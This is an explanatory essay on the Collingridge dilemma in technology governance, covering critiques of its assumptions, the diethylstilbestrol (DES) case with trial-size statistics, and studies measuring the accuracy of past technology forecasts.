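# The Collingridge dilemma and the limits of technological foresight: why societies struggle to foresee and govern powerful technologies

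## What the Collingridge dilemma says

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem in governing technology that David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to tell what needs changing. Once the effects appear, people know what they would like to change, but change is now slow and expensive. For Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), the technology critic Evgeny Morozov chose a compact version that begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." The dilemma is now a standard reference in technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform public decisions.

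Collingridge was British and lived from 1945 to 2005, according to Wellcome Collection's *David Collingridge*. He worked at the Technology Policy Unit of the University of Aston. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) dates his active research from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. It describes the aim of that research as giving more say over technology to people whom decision-makers usually leave out. It also finds that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the argument around it.

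Collingridge was thinking of large industrial technologies. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, traces the dilemma mainly to experience in the 1960s and 1970s with nuclear power and the main sources of air and water pollution, and also to the longer history of the car. Over his career Collingridge also studied system-built high-rise buildings, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle. Most of these take years to build and require a great deal of capital before anyone learns whether they were a good idea. A rule drawn from such technologies may not apply as strongly to a product that its maker can change overnight.

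Collingridge's clearest example is the car, as Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol, the drain on non-renewable resources or the changes in social life. Today those harms are well known, but the car is very hard to change.

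### The information problem and the control problem

Collingridge started from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. Someone must know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and someone must be able to change it to avoid them. The information problem is that harmful effects are hard to know about before a technology is in wide use. The control problem, which some writers call the power problem, is that the technology is hard to change afterwards.

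The dilemma arises only when a technology's effects are hard to foresee and the technology quickly becomes hard to change, so that knowledge of the effects comes too late. If the effects were hard to foresee but the technology always stayed easy to change, society could wait for problems to appear and then fix them, suffering only the harm done in the meantime. If the technology quickly became hard to change but its effects were easy to foresee, society could settle the design beforehand, as engineers do with a bridge.

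The dilemma can be stated more precisely with two dates, where K is the date by which people know enough to justify intervening and C is the last date on which they can still intervene without excessive expense or disruption. If K falls before C, they have a period of length C − K in which to exercise informed control. Collingridge thought that K commonly falls after C, which leaves no such period. Better forecasting makes K earlier, and a more flexible design makes C later.

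Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Towards a prospective technology assessment*, quote a passage in which Collingridge allows for early suspicions of harm. He thought that people at that stage lack the confidence to justify disruptive controls. What counts as "enough" knowledge, and so K, therefore depends on the measure in question. A ban needs strong evidence, while a duty to keep records needs much less and could reasonably come years earlier.

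Collingridge never wrote the dilemma out as a formal argument, so Croy did. In his version, anyone trying to control a technology must either predict its consequences early or react as they unfold. Early predictions are unreliable and developed technologies are rigid, so the attempt fails either way. The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of its premises.

Croy argues that people can forecast most technologies to some degree and can understand them before it is too late to change them. The electric car was in one sense a new product in 1990, but people could foresee its consequences far better than people in 1908 could foresee those of the car. Collingridge gave no test for when a technology counts as new, and he was vague about where "early" ends and "late" begins. If the change from early to late is gradual, there may be a middle period in which people know some of a technology's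 consequences and can still influence them. The length of that period will vary by technology and has to be determined from evidence.

### Risk, uncertainty, ignorance and entrenchment

Decision theorists separate several ways of not knowing the future. Under risk, a decision-maker knows all the possible outcomes and the probability of each. She can multiply the value v of every outcome by its probability p and add up the results,

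expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ,

and then choose the option with the highest total. Under uncertainty she can still list the outcomes but has no sound probabilities to put on them. Under ignorance the list itself has gaps. A town council of 1908 with a good file of accident reports might have treated collisions as a risk. The number of residents who would one day own a car was an uncertainty. Poisoning by a fuel additive was not on anybody's list.

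Collingridge held that decisions about new technologies are decisions under ignorance. He therefore rejected Bayesian decision theory, in which people assign probabilities to outcomes, revise them as evidence comes in and maximise expected value. An expected value that leaves out unknown outcomes cannot guide a decision. Genus and Stirling report that he also considered a single aggregated probability misleading because it hides what nobody knows.

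Croy observes that Collingridge used "ignorance" in two senses. Sometimes he meant the formal condition just described, and sometimes only that people cannot predict a particular technology's effects well enough to warrant controls. Ignorance in the second sense comes in degrees. Formal ignorance, taken strictly, supports no policy, cautious or bold, because someone who knew nothing about what the available options would lead to might as well choose among them at random.

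Entrenchment is the main process behind the control problem. As investments, habits, interests and other technologies come to depend on a technology, it becomes harder and more expensive to change. Collingridge stressed that technologies depend on each other, so changing one means changing many others. A country that wants to replace the petrol engine must also deal with its refineries, filling stations and repair shops. Parson puts more weight on politics, arguing that a technology acquires people and firms with a stake in it, who resist controls.

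### Three assumptions underneath the dilemma

In their other 2010 paper, *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt identify three assumptions the dilemma rests on, about time, knowledge and power. In Croy's version, the assumption about time supports the either/or premise, the one about knowledge supports the premise that prediction fails, and the one about power supports the premise that reaction fails.

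Collingridge assumed that a technology moves in a line from research through development to the market, and that outsiders can steer it more easily during research than once it is on the market. This linear picture leaves out the feedback between users, makers and laboratories. If it is false, there is no single date when the chance to steer a technology ends. Research continues throughout the process, so each new version or branch has its own early period, when people can still choose a different design. The electric car brought such a period to an old product. These later chances are limited, though, because changing the engine leaves in place the road networks and commuter suburbs that earlier decisions produced.

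Collingridge counted only factual predictions of consequences as knowledge. Liebert and Schmidt reply that people can know other things at the outset, such as what researchers intend and what a line of work could realistically achieve. Schmidt (2022), in *Technology and the future*, goes further, claiming that experts can in principle identify harmful side effects very early because many new technologies extend or combine older ones whose behaviour is already familiar. He gives nuclear technology as an example. If he is right, regulators could justify controls before harm occurs, and the first horn of the dilemma would no longer hold.

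The best support for Schmidt's claim comes from ordinary pollution. An engine whose parts are all new may still burn fuel and give off gases that chemists understand well, and Parson argues that most of the big successes in managing environmental and safety risks over forty years were of this kind. But knowing a technology's predecessor is little help in predicting effects that arise from how millions of people behave once they own the new version, and Parson places such risks among the hard cases. So the knowledge assumption looks false for some effects of a technology and true for others, and a regulator may face both kinds in the same product.

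Collingridge treated power over a technology as control that politicians and officials exert from outside, through laws and directives. But if researchers, engineers and funders also shape the technology from within, they may still be able to change it when a legislature no longer can, so late control need not fail. Liebert and Schmidt conclude that the dilemma arises only for someone who looks at technology from the outside.

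That is too strong, because an engineer at a car company in 1908 could foresee leaded petrol no better than a member of parliament could. And the people best placed to alter an entrenched technology are often those who earn their living from it. Genus and Stirling raise a related worry about "responsible innovation", a movement in research policy that took the dilemma as its starting point. Its practitioners have mostly brought together scientists, funders, policy-makers and firms, and have paid less attention to citizens and campaign groups, but including more insiders does not by itself make anyone answerable to the public.

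Liebert and Schmidt think that the dilemma's assumptions have weakened as basic research and practical application have merged, and that this gives assessors a better chance of influencing research while its goals are still open. They do not claim to have eliminated the dilemma.

### Failing to foresee, failing to act, acting and failing

A technology can do avoidable harm because people fail to foresee an effect, foresee it but do nothing, or take action that does not work. The dilemma explains only some of these failures.

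The information problem is the failure to foresee a technology's consequences. Sometimes nobody could have known them. At other times the knowledge was available, but the way people think or organise themselves kept them from using it. In this report, a "syndrome" is a recurring pattern of error, in individual judgement or in institutions, that keeps people from foreseeing consequences or acting on warnings. Syndromes make foresight worse than unavoidable ignorance alone would.

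Collingridge described a self-fulfilling forecast in energy planning, which he called the hedging circle. Planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast high demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more energy because it is plentiful. The forecast comes true, the planners feel vindicated, and building more large stations looks safer than investing in efficiency or smaller plants. The circle doesn't depend on the future of energy being unknowable. Genus and Stirling add that later experience has exposed the fallacy in the planners' reasoning.

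Foreseeing an effect and failing to act is a different problem, because the knowledge already exists. Opponents of a control will say that the source of the harm is too small to matter, too valuable to burden or unfairly singled out, or that no acceptable substitute exists. Parson observes that advocates of control often lose at first even when the science is clear, as when countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up. More research would not have prevented that delay. *Technology assessment and the governance of automated vehicles* (2024) similarly argues that missing knowledge is not the central difficulty in governing self-driving cars, at least in Germany. Analysts who treat every late regulation as a Collingridge dilemma will keep recommending forecasts to governments that lack agreement or political will.

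When action fails because a technology is already entrenched, that is the control problem. For example, a rule may arrive after too many people depend on what it forbids. Action can also fail early because of bad information. In the 1930s the scientist Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings became the basis for an incorrect safe-exposure limit, which gave officials a rule but false comfort. Parson gives another example, technology assessments and environmental impact assessments, which were meant to guide decisions in advance but have often been reduced to procedural requirements.

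### What Collingridge concluded

Readers often take the dilemma as proof that societies cannot control technology. Liebert and Schmidt note that it can encourage pessimism about control that fits with technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own momentum regardless of what people want. In its strongest form, the dilemma would make adequate control impossible, but Parson argues that history, including the cases discussed later, plainly refutes this.

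Collingridge's own version of the dilemma is less stark. He called control difficult and "not rarely impossible", which leaves many cases where it is possible. In his preface he describes whether people can control their technology as one of the most pressing questions of the time, and in the rest of the book he proposes ways to do so. Liebert and Schmidt think he was, if anything, too hopeful. They read him as believing that his criteria could remove the dilemma altogether, and they suspect that a society that took those criteria seriously might stop developing new technologies.

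Collingridge expected little from better forecasting. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can refute theories but never prove them, and applied the idea to decisions. He argued that nobody can justify a decision in advance, that mistakes are unavoidable, and that the demand for full justification pushes officials to hide their doubts. He therefore focused on the other half of the dilemma, the difficulty of changing a technology once it is established. He looked for decisions that people can quickly and cheaply discover to be wrong and reverse, a property he called corrigibility.

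Collingridge did think that planners could know some useful things early. They can study past decisions of the same kind and look for warning signs of inflexibility in the technology itself: long lead times, large units, high capital costs, and dependence on special infrastructure. These signs are visible at the design stage, so he concluded that planners can judge a system's flexibility without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings.

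Croy argues that the weak point of Collingridge's approach is that it still needs some foresight. Flexibility costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and a developer has to decide how much of it to buy. That depends on how frequent and severe mistakes are likely to be, which is a prediction about the technology's surroundings. Croy seems right about this. A planner can see from the drawings that a reactor will be hard to change, but whether an alternative is worth the extra cost depends on what might go wrong.

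## Why the effects of a new technology are hard to know early

A planner deciding how much flexibility is worth having needs some idea of what might go wrong. Several obstacles make that hard to know while a technology is new. More research before launch would remove some of them, but others remain until a great many people have used the technology or decades have passed.

### The design is still changing

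Many notorious predictions about technology were fair judgements of its first version. Rosenberg observes in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that new technologies usually start out very primitive. Before 1950, the common view was that a few computers could meet world demand, and Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market. Computers then were machines like ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, which filled a room more than 100 feet long and needed 18,000 vacuum tubes to work at the same time. Watson may have been about right on the demand for such machines, but he failed to foresee how small, cheap, fast and reliable computers would become.

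Leading scientists made the same kind of mistake about the jet engine. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged a gas turbine for aircraft impractical because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, while piston engines weighed little more than one. Within a year British engineers were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

According to surveys Rosenberg cites, about 80% of research and development spending went on improving existing products. Someone assessing a new technology therefore studies a version that its maker is already working to replace. A thorough safety inspection of ENIAC, an early electronic computer, could have revealed much about the dangers of heat and electric shock, but nothing about identity theft.

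### Unplanned uses and missing inventions

Rosenberg argues that people misjudge new technologies partly out of habit, because they tend to see a new technology as a supplement to the old one. They once saw railways as feeders for canals. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy", and the telegraph company Western Union turned down the chance to buy it for $100,000. Inventors have the same habit. The computer pioneer Howard Aiken said in 1956 that if a machine for solving differential equations also turned out to suit department-store billing, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered".

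New uses matter for safety because they bring new users, doses and settings. Doctors first prescribed beta-blockers for two heart conditions, but by the 1990s they were prescribing them for more than 20, including alcoholism. A safety study of heart patients could not cover everyone who later took the drugs.

Some uses also depend on a second invention. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first refused to patent the laser, arguing that light waves had never been important in communications. The laser was little use for telephony without optical fibre, which existed only in a crude form in the early 1960s, so the lawyers would have had to foresee the development of fibre to see what the laser was worth. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, and the first fibre-optic one, in 1988, carried 40,000. Electric power depended on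 many other changes. Dynamos arrived in the early 1880s, but factories had to be redesigned around electric motors, and the productivity gains did not appear until the 1920s.

Rosenberg calls his own evidence anecdotal, and he deliberately chose innovations that became enormously important. Any modest early forecast will look foolish in such a sample. A sample of failed inventions would instead show forecasts that were too optimistic. Joel Mokyr, in a comment published with Rosenberg's paper, recalls that people in the mid-twentieth century expected space travel to be common by the 1990s. Rosenberg's cases therefore show that informed people can miss the main use of a major technology, but not how often they do. Measuring that would require forecasts scored against outcomes. The cases also mostly concern missed markets, and failing to foresee a use implies failing to foresee a harm only when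 the harm comes from that use.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

Karl Popper offered a general reason why such failures are unavoidable. His target was historicism, by which he meant the belief that scholars can discover where history is heading. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
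3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

*Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, in which he claimed to have established this "for strictly logical reasons". The second premise is attractive because a complete prediction of a discovery would have to state what the discovery is, and anyone who could do that would already have made it. The lawyers at Bell Labs, for example, could not have specified a workable optical fibre without inventing one.

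But the premise is much weaker when a prediction doesn't specify what the new knowledge will be. An engineer in 1950 could reasonably have expected computers to shrink without any idea of the integrated circuit. The conclusion also applies only to the extent that history depends on new knowledge. Burning petrol, for example, gives off carbon monoxide whatever scientists discover next.

Most claims about a technology's effects are conditional. Technology assessors usually make claims such as "if this many cars burn leaded petrol, this much lead will reach the air." Mises Wire mentions, but sets aside, a similar defence of Marx, that he described tendencies and never made the unconditional predictions Popper attacked. Mokyr also allows negative claims. A biologist can say that a 300-pound insect would not survive, although she cannot say which species will appear next. Mokyr denies that narrowing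 the possibilities in this way counts as prediction, but it may be enough for a regulator, who does not need to know which of the other outcomes will happen if she can rule out the worst.

Popper's argument shows that nobody can write the full history of a technology in advance, but not that any particular harm was unforeseeable. Many harms depend on facts of chemistry or biology that are already true when the product goes on sale, and people fail to foresee these harms because they do not yet know those facts.

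### How people adapt

Even a finished device with a settled purpose can behave unexpectedly in use. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, cites a computerised system for doctors' orders that was meant to reduce medical error. Patient deaths rose significantly after its introduction, and the system did not perform in real situations as its designers had expected. Engineers at Bell Labs had a milder problem with electronic telephone switching. According to a company history quoted in Rosenberg's *Inside the Black Box*, they could find all the programming faults only by putting the system into service with real traffic.

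People may also change their behaviour because a technology works well. When cars use less fuel per mile, driving becomes cheaper and people drive more. According to Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this "rebound effect" cancels up to a third of the fuel savings.

Some of these effects are easier to learn about than others. One hospital can try an ordering system before others buy it, and economists can estimate the rebound from how drivers responded to earlier changes in cost. Andrews distinguishes between unintended and unanticipated consequences. A doctor who prescribes a painkiller does not intend the drowsiness, but she expects it and tells the patient not to drive. The rebound is also unintended, but planners can allow for it once someone has measured it.

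### Harms that appear only at scale

Some harms build up from many small contributions. In Los Angeles in the 1950s, Haagen-Smit discovered that exhaust from a city's cars can react in sunlight to form smog, although the exhaust of a single car disperses. A test on one car could measure its emissions, but predicting the smog would also require knowing about the reaction and guessing the number of cars.

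Other harms are present from the first user but are too rare to show up in a test. Suppose a drug injures 1 person in 10,000, and a company tries it on 3,000 people. If each person's risk is p and the trial has n people, the chance of seeing no injury at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74.

If a drug causes a particular injury in one of every 10,000 people who take it, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of finding no cases. If the company then sells the drug to 10 million people, about 1,000 of them will suffer the injury.

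A clean trial does say something about how large the risk could be. To find the highest risk that is still consistent with seeing no cases, statisticians commonly look for the p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the "rule of three", if a trial of n people finds no cases of a harm, we can be 95% confident that the risk is no higher than about 3/n. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases therefore rules out a risk above 1 in 1,000 at that confidence level, but it can't rule out a risk of 1 in 10,000. By the same rule, a trial needs about 3/p people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm with risk p, so a harm that is ten times rarer requires a trial ten times larger.

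| True risk | Chance that a trial of 3,000 shows no case | People needed for a 95% chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | practically none | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 300,000 |

These numbers overstate a trial's ability to detect harm. They hold only if a single case is enough to raise the alarm, which is true only of a condition that is very rare without the drug. If 1% of people have a heart problem anyway and the drug raises that to 1.1%, the extra risk is 1 in 1,000. But by the standard sample-size formula, researchers would need about 163,000 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detection also depends on the injury occurring before the trial ends and on doctors looking for it, and neither was the case with diethylstilbestrol.

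### DES

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that Charles Dodds and colleagues first made in 1938. It was cheap and unpatented, and companies sold it under more than 200 brand names. Ibarreta and Swan's *The DES story* describes how doctors came to give it to pregnant women. In the 1940s, doctors believed that low oestrogen caused miscarriage, when it is a consequence of miscarriage. Two researchers, Olive and George Smith, reported good results from trials without control groups, and in 1947 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved DES for preventing miscarriage. One advertisement recommended it for "routine prophylaxis in all pregnancies".

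Estimates of how many people the drug reached vary widely. The US National Institutes of Health put the number at 4.8 million pregnant women in the United States, while the Institute of Medicine's *DES Case Study* (1994) gives 1.5 million exposed babies.

Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston saw seven young women with adenocarcinoma of the vagina, mostly of the clear-cell type. The hospital had never before recorded vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. Arthur Herbst, who treated them, later said of the clear-cell tumour that "none of us had heard of it in young people", as UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* reports.

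Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, compared these seven patients and one from elsewhere with 32 healthy women, four for each patient, born in the same hospital within five days of her. The researchers interviewed all the mothers about their pregnancies, asking about drugs, bleeding, earlier miscarriages, smoking, X-rays and breastfeeding. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, but none of the healthy women's mothers had.

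This evidence is very strong, even though it comes from only 40 women. In seven of the eight sets of five women, exactly one woman had a mother who took DES, and each time she was the patient. If the drug had nothing to do with the cancer, that would happen by chance one time in five in any one set, and one time in 78,125 (5⁷) in all seven. A study that starts with patients and looks back can investigate a rare disease without a vast sample, but only after the disease has occurred and someone has noticed it.

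Herbst and colleagues were cautious about their result. Mothers who took DES often had a history of bleeding or miscarriage, and both were also somewhat more common among the patients' mothers. Records of 675 women treated with DES at another Boston hospital showed only one such cancer. The researchers asked for more research but advised against giving DES in pregnancy. A second study confirmed the link within months, and in November 1971 the FDA told doctors not to use the drug in pregnancy. The Institute of Medicine cites an estimate that about 30,000 American babies had been exposed that year alone.

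The discovery owed a lot to chance. Ibarreta and Swan point out that DES use had been heavy around Massachusetts General because the Smiths had done their early work there. If the seven patients had gone to seven different hospitals, doctors might have seen each case as a curiosity. Without the cancer cases, doctors would probably never have connected DES with the much more common damage it did to daughters' reproductive health.

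Hoover, Hyer and colleagues (2011), in *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero to Diethylstilbestrol*, measured that damage by following 4,653 exposed women and 1,927 unexposed women. Four of the exposed women, about 0.1%, developed the clear-cell cancer. But 33.3% of the exposed women had experienced infertility by the age of 45, compared with 15.5% of the unexposed women. Among those who gave birth, 53.3% of the exposed women had a premature delivery, compared with 17.8% of the unexposed women. A gynaecologist seeing one infertile patient in 1975 had no particular reason to ask about a drug her mother took in 1950.

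### What research could have shown, and what took time

The fact that mattered most for the decision, that DES didn't work, was available early. In the early 1950s researchers at the University of Chicago gave DES to half the women in a large trial and a placebo to the other half, without telling any of them they were in a trial, and found no significant benefit. Ibarreta and Swan note that the methods for such a trial existed before DES went on the market for this use. They also report that in 1978 two researchers reanalysed the figures published in 1953, using methods available in 1953, and found that DES had increased the risk of the outcomes it was sold to prevent. Use declined after the trials of the 1950s, but many doctors kept prescribing it.

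Doctors didn't need to know that DES caused cancer to stop giving it to pregnant women, because no risk is worth taking for a drug that doesn't work. For that decision, K, the date by which people know enough to intervene, was 1953 at the latest.

Laboratory work also raised some suspicion, and could have raised more. Reports that DES caused cancer in animals began in 1938. In 1945 a doctor who had been an early promoter of the drug described darkened skin on newborn babies, a sign that the hormone was acting on them in the womb. By 1963 researchers had reported that injecting newborn mice with oestrogen could cause cervical cancer. Mice mature in weeks, so scientists could have raised exposed offspring to adulthood long before the first human daughters grew up. Such results were reason enough to follow the children, though they could not have shown whether any women would fall ill, or how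 many.

Different people held these pieces of evidence, and few seem to have put them together. In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, Gogoll (2026) describes the same problem in software companies and complains that Collingridge named a problem of timing without explaining its cause. An engineer may know that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, but think of this as a technical trade-off and never consider privacy.

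Following the children of the Chicago trial would have revealed some harms and probably missed others. Hoover and colleagues report that researchers later traced 338 of the exposed daughters, 83% of the total, so there were about 407. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance that none of the 407 would develop the clear-cell cancer is 0.999⁴⁰⁷, or about 67%, so researchers would more likely than not have missed it, even with perfect records kept for decades. But differences in infertility and premature birth as large as those Hoover and colleagues found show up clearly in a few hundred women. Researchers could have detected these harms without millions of prescriptions, by waiting until the daughters were old enough to have children and then asking them about infertility and premature births.

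Waiting to see a technology's effects is only useful if people know roughly what to look for. Parson finds in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that nearly all the most contentious environmental problems of the past half century involved a newly discovered way of causing harm, as when chemists realised that CFCs could destroy ozone. In the 1990s Theo Colborn and colleagues showed that some chemicals already notorious for building up in animals' fat could also disrupt hormones, at much lower concentrations. Tests for harm from buildup would have passed those concentrations as safe.

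Nobody knows how many other drugs have effects like those of DES. According to Prescrire (2016), a French journal that reviews medicines, DES was probably not an exception, because robust long-term studies hardly exist. It cited the long delay before doctors took account of the risk of autism in children whose mothers had taken the drug valproic acid during pregnancy. Evidence was also accumulating that DES harmed the grandchildren of women who took it, some for only a few weeks.

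## How accurate forecasts of technology have been

A few researchers have checked old lists of technology forecasts against events, item by item, to measure how often such forecasts fail. Famous mistakes such as Watson's about the computer cannot show that rate. In these studies, the share of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead that proved right ranges from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread comes from how the researchers chose the forecasts and what they counted as a success.

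### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the American military strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts with backgrounds in industry and academia rate each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 3 meant something that might still happen, and a 5 meant a prediction that made the judge wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 of the 100 forecasts averaged 2 or better, the threshold for counting as right.

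The judges gave the highest marks to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business and satellite broadcasts to homes, and the lowest to those of human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half of the others. Albright suggests that by 1967 these technologies had been getting better and cheaper for long enough that forecasters could extend the trend. Watson had no such trend to extend in the 1940s.

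Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2017), who studied long-range forecasting for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered a more charitable reading of that remark and rejected it. Straight after the hundred innovations, Kahn and Wiener gave 25 "less likely" ones, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one in favour are a probability of

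5 / (5 + 1) ≈ 83%,

so they must have thought each of the hundred more than 83% likely. A planner can work with forecasts that come true 45% of the time if the forecaster says 45%. One who hears "very likely" will commit too much money to them.

### Military technology in 2020

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) report much better results. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in or around 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

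The scoring rule was generous. A forecast counted as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a tested and qualified system, a product on sale or even an experimental version in use, even if no army had widely adopted the technology. Kott and Perconti also left out statements too vague to assess, and they treated claims that something was possible if research went well as flat predictions that it would exist.

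The list contains two forecasts that cannot both come true. One is that lasers on combat aircraft can destroy other aircraft, and the other is that no laser weapons are available on ground or air platforms. Because the forecasts come from several people, the average describes the group, not a view that any one planner could have acted on. The assessors had also given their verdicts by 2018, before the target year. Kott and Perconti, senior figures at the Army's main research laboratory, concluded that such forecasts are accurate enough to guide spending on long-term research.

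### Getting the date right

A stricter test is whether an event happens roughly when predicted. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) drew on a project that analysed about 300 forecasts for the US Department of Defense. A forecast succeeded only if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon. For example, a technology predicted in 1990 to arrive in 2000 had to arrive between 1997 and 2003. According to Kott and Perconti's summary of the results, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did.

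Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of the forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend line, predicted dates most accurately. Forecasts from experts had the highest number of events that eventually happened, and Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen.

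Neither the effect of horizon nor this division of labour appeared in a larger sample. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same 30% rule to 16 reports from 1964 to 2000, on subjects from space technology to population. Mullins, who had also worked on the earlier study, could verify 435 forecasts of ten or more years, of which 152 (35%) succeeded. The rate was 34% for forecasts of exactly ten years and 36% for those of more than twenty.

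The 30% rule may partly hide the effect of forecast length on accuracy, since it allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one. But Fye and colleagues used the same rule and still found a steep fall in accuracy. The drop from 38% to 14% does not establish a general law.

Only about a third of the expert forecasts in Mullins's sample had come true by the time of the check, whether or not on the predicted date, compared with two-thirds of the forecasts from quantitative trends. This is weak evidence against experts in general, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by RAND, an American research organisation. Some of its entries were odd, such as the prediction that by 1984 the military would have a light rocket weapon that one soldier could use, although the bazooka had been in service since 1942.

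Mullins claims in the summary that every forecasting method beats an uninformed guess, but the results support this only for trends, models and scenarios. Forecasts from these methods succeeded between 31% and 49% of the time, while a guess would succeed 21% of the time. The expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time, so on this evidence they were no better than guesses. The statistical test behind Mullins's claim found only that no method did clearly worse than guessing, which doesn't establish that all of them did better.

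### Why the hit rates differ

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, forecast in 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of "good" or better | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, forecast in the 1990s for about 2020 | A working system exists somewhere, with partial credit | Average score 0.76 |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
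| Mullins, technology only | 128 forecasts, ten years or more ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon | 37% |

The scoring rule accounts for some of the gap between 14% and 76%. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a weapon would exist by 2020, and it passed its tests in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that as a success because the weapon existed by the deadline. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because it arrived 15 years early and their rule allows only 7.5. Albright, Kott and Perconti, and Fye and colleagues also all found that forecasts of computing or information technology were more accurate than those in other fields, so a list with many computing forecasts will score well.

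Scoring vaguely worded forecasts takes a lot of judgment. Mullins's team needed at least moderate interpretation to verify 41% of its forecasts, and could not verify 43% of the forecasts it had considered specific enough to check. The software engineer Dan Luu, who scored the records of well-known futurists, found most of Alvin Toffler's predictions too vague to score.

Accuracy scores also depend on how bold the forecasts are. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, and explained that Caplan mostly makes very conservative predictions and bets against other people's bad ones. A forecaster who predicts that next year will be much like this one can build an excellent record without giving any warning of change. To correct for this, a scorer would need to know how likely other informed people thought each event was at the time. Muehlhauser could find no such baseline for Kahn and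 Wiener's forecasts.

All these studies start from what people predicted, and they measure

hits ÷ forecasts made.

Someone who wants to avoid surprises also needs to know

developments that someone forecast ÷ important developments that occurred.

A forecaster could score 100% on the first measure and close to zero on the second. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not attempt the second, and they consider a missed technology as serious as a false prediction. A miss may be more serious when the aim is to control harmful technologies. A list of correct forecasts from the 1940s would not have helped a doctor prescribing DES if the list omitted infertility in the daughters of women who took the drug.

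### Capabilities and effects

Forecasting what a technology will be able to do is different from forecasting how it will change society. An engineer in 1908 might have predicted that ordinary families would be able to afford cars, but not foreseen smog or commuter suburbs.

The studies above mostly tested forecasts of capabilities. Kott and Perconti chose to do this because they wanted to judge the technology alone, and they argued that whether an army buys a weapon depends on politics and on whether there is a war. That makes sense for a research manager, but a regulator who learns that a technology will exist by 2040 still doesn't know whether anyone will use it. The economist John Kay points out that some of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts failed for lack of demand. Automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible, but people did not want them.

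Some forecasters predict adoption, which is only one step towards a technology's social effects. Kott and Perconti cite TechCast, a project in which experts estimate when 30% of potential users in industrialised countries will have adopted a technology. The project reported typical errors of one to three years on forecasts ten years ahead.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions of technologies in that period with their predictions of the technologies' effects. Fewer than half of all the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions of effects were significantly less accurate than those of the technologies themselves. Technical expertise barely improved accuracy, and expertise in the particular field did not improve it at all.

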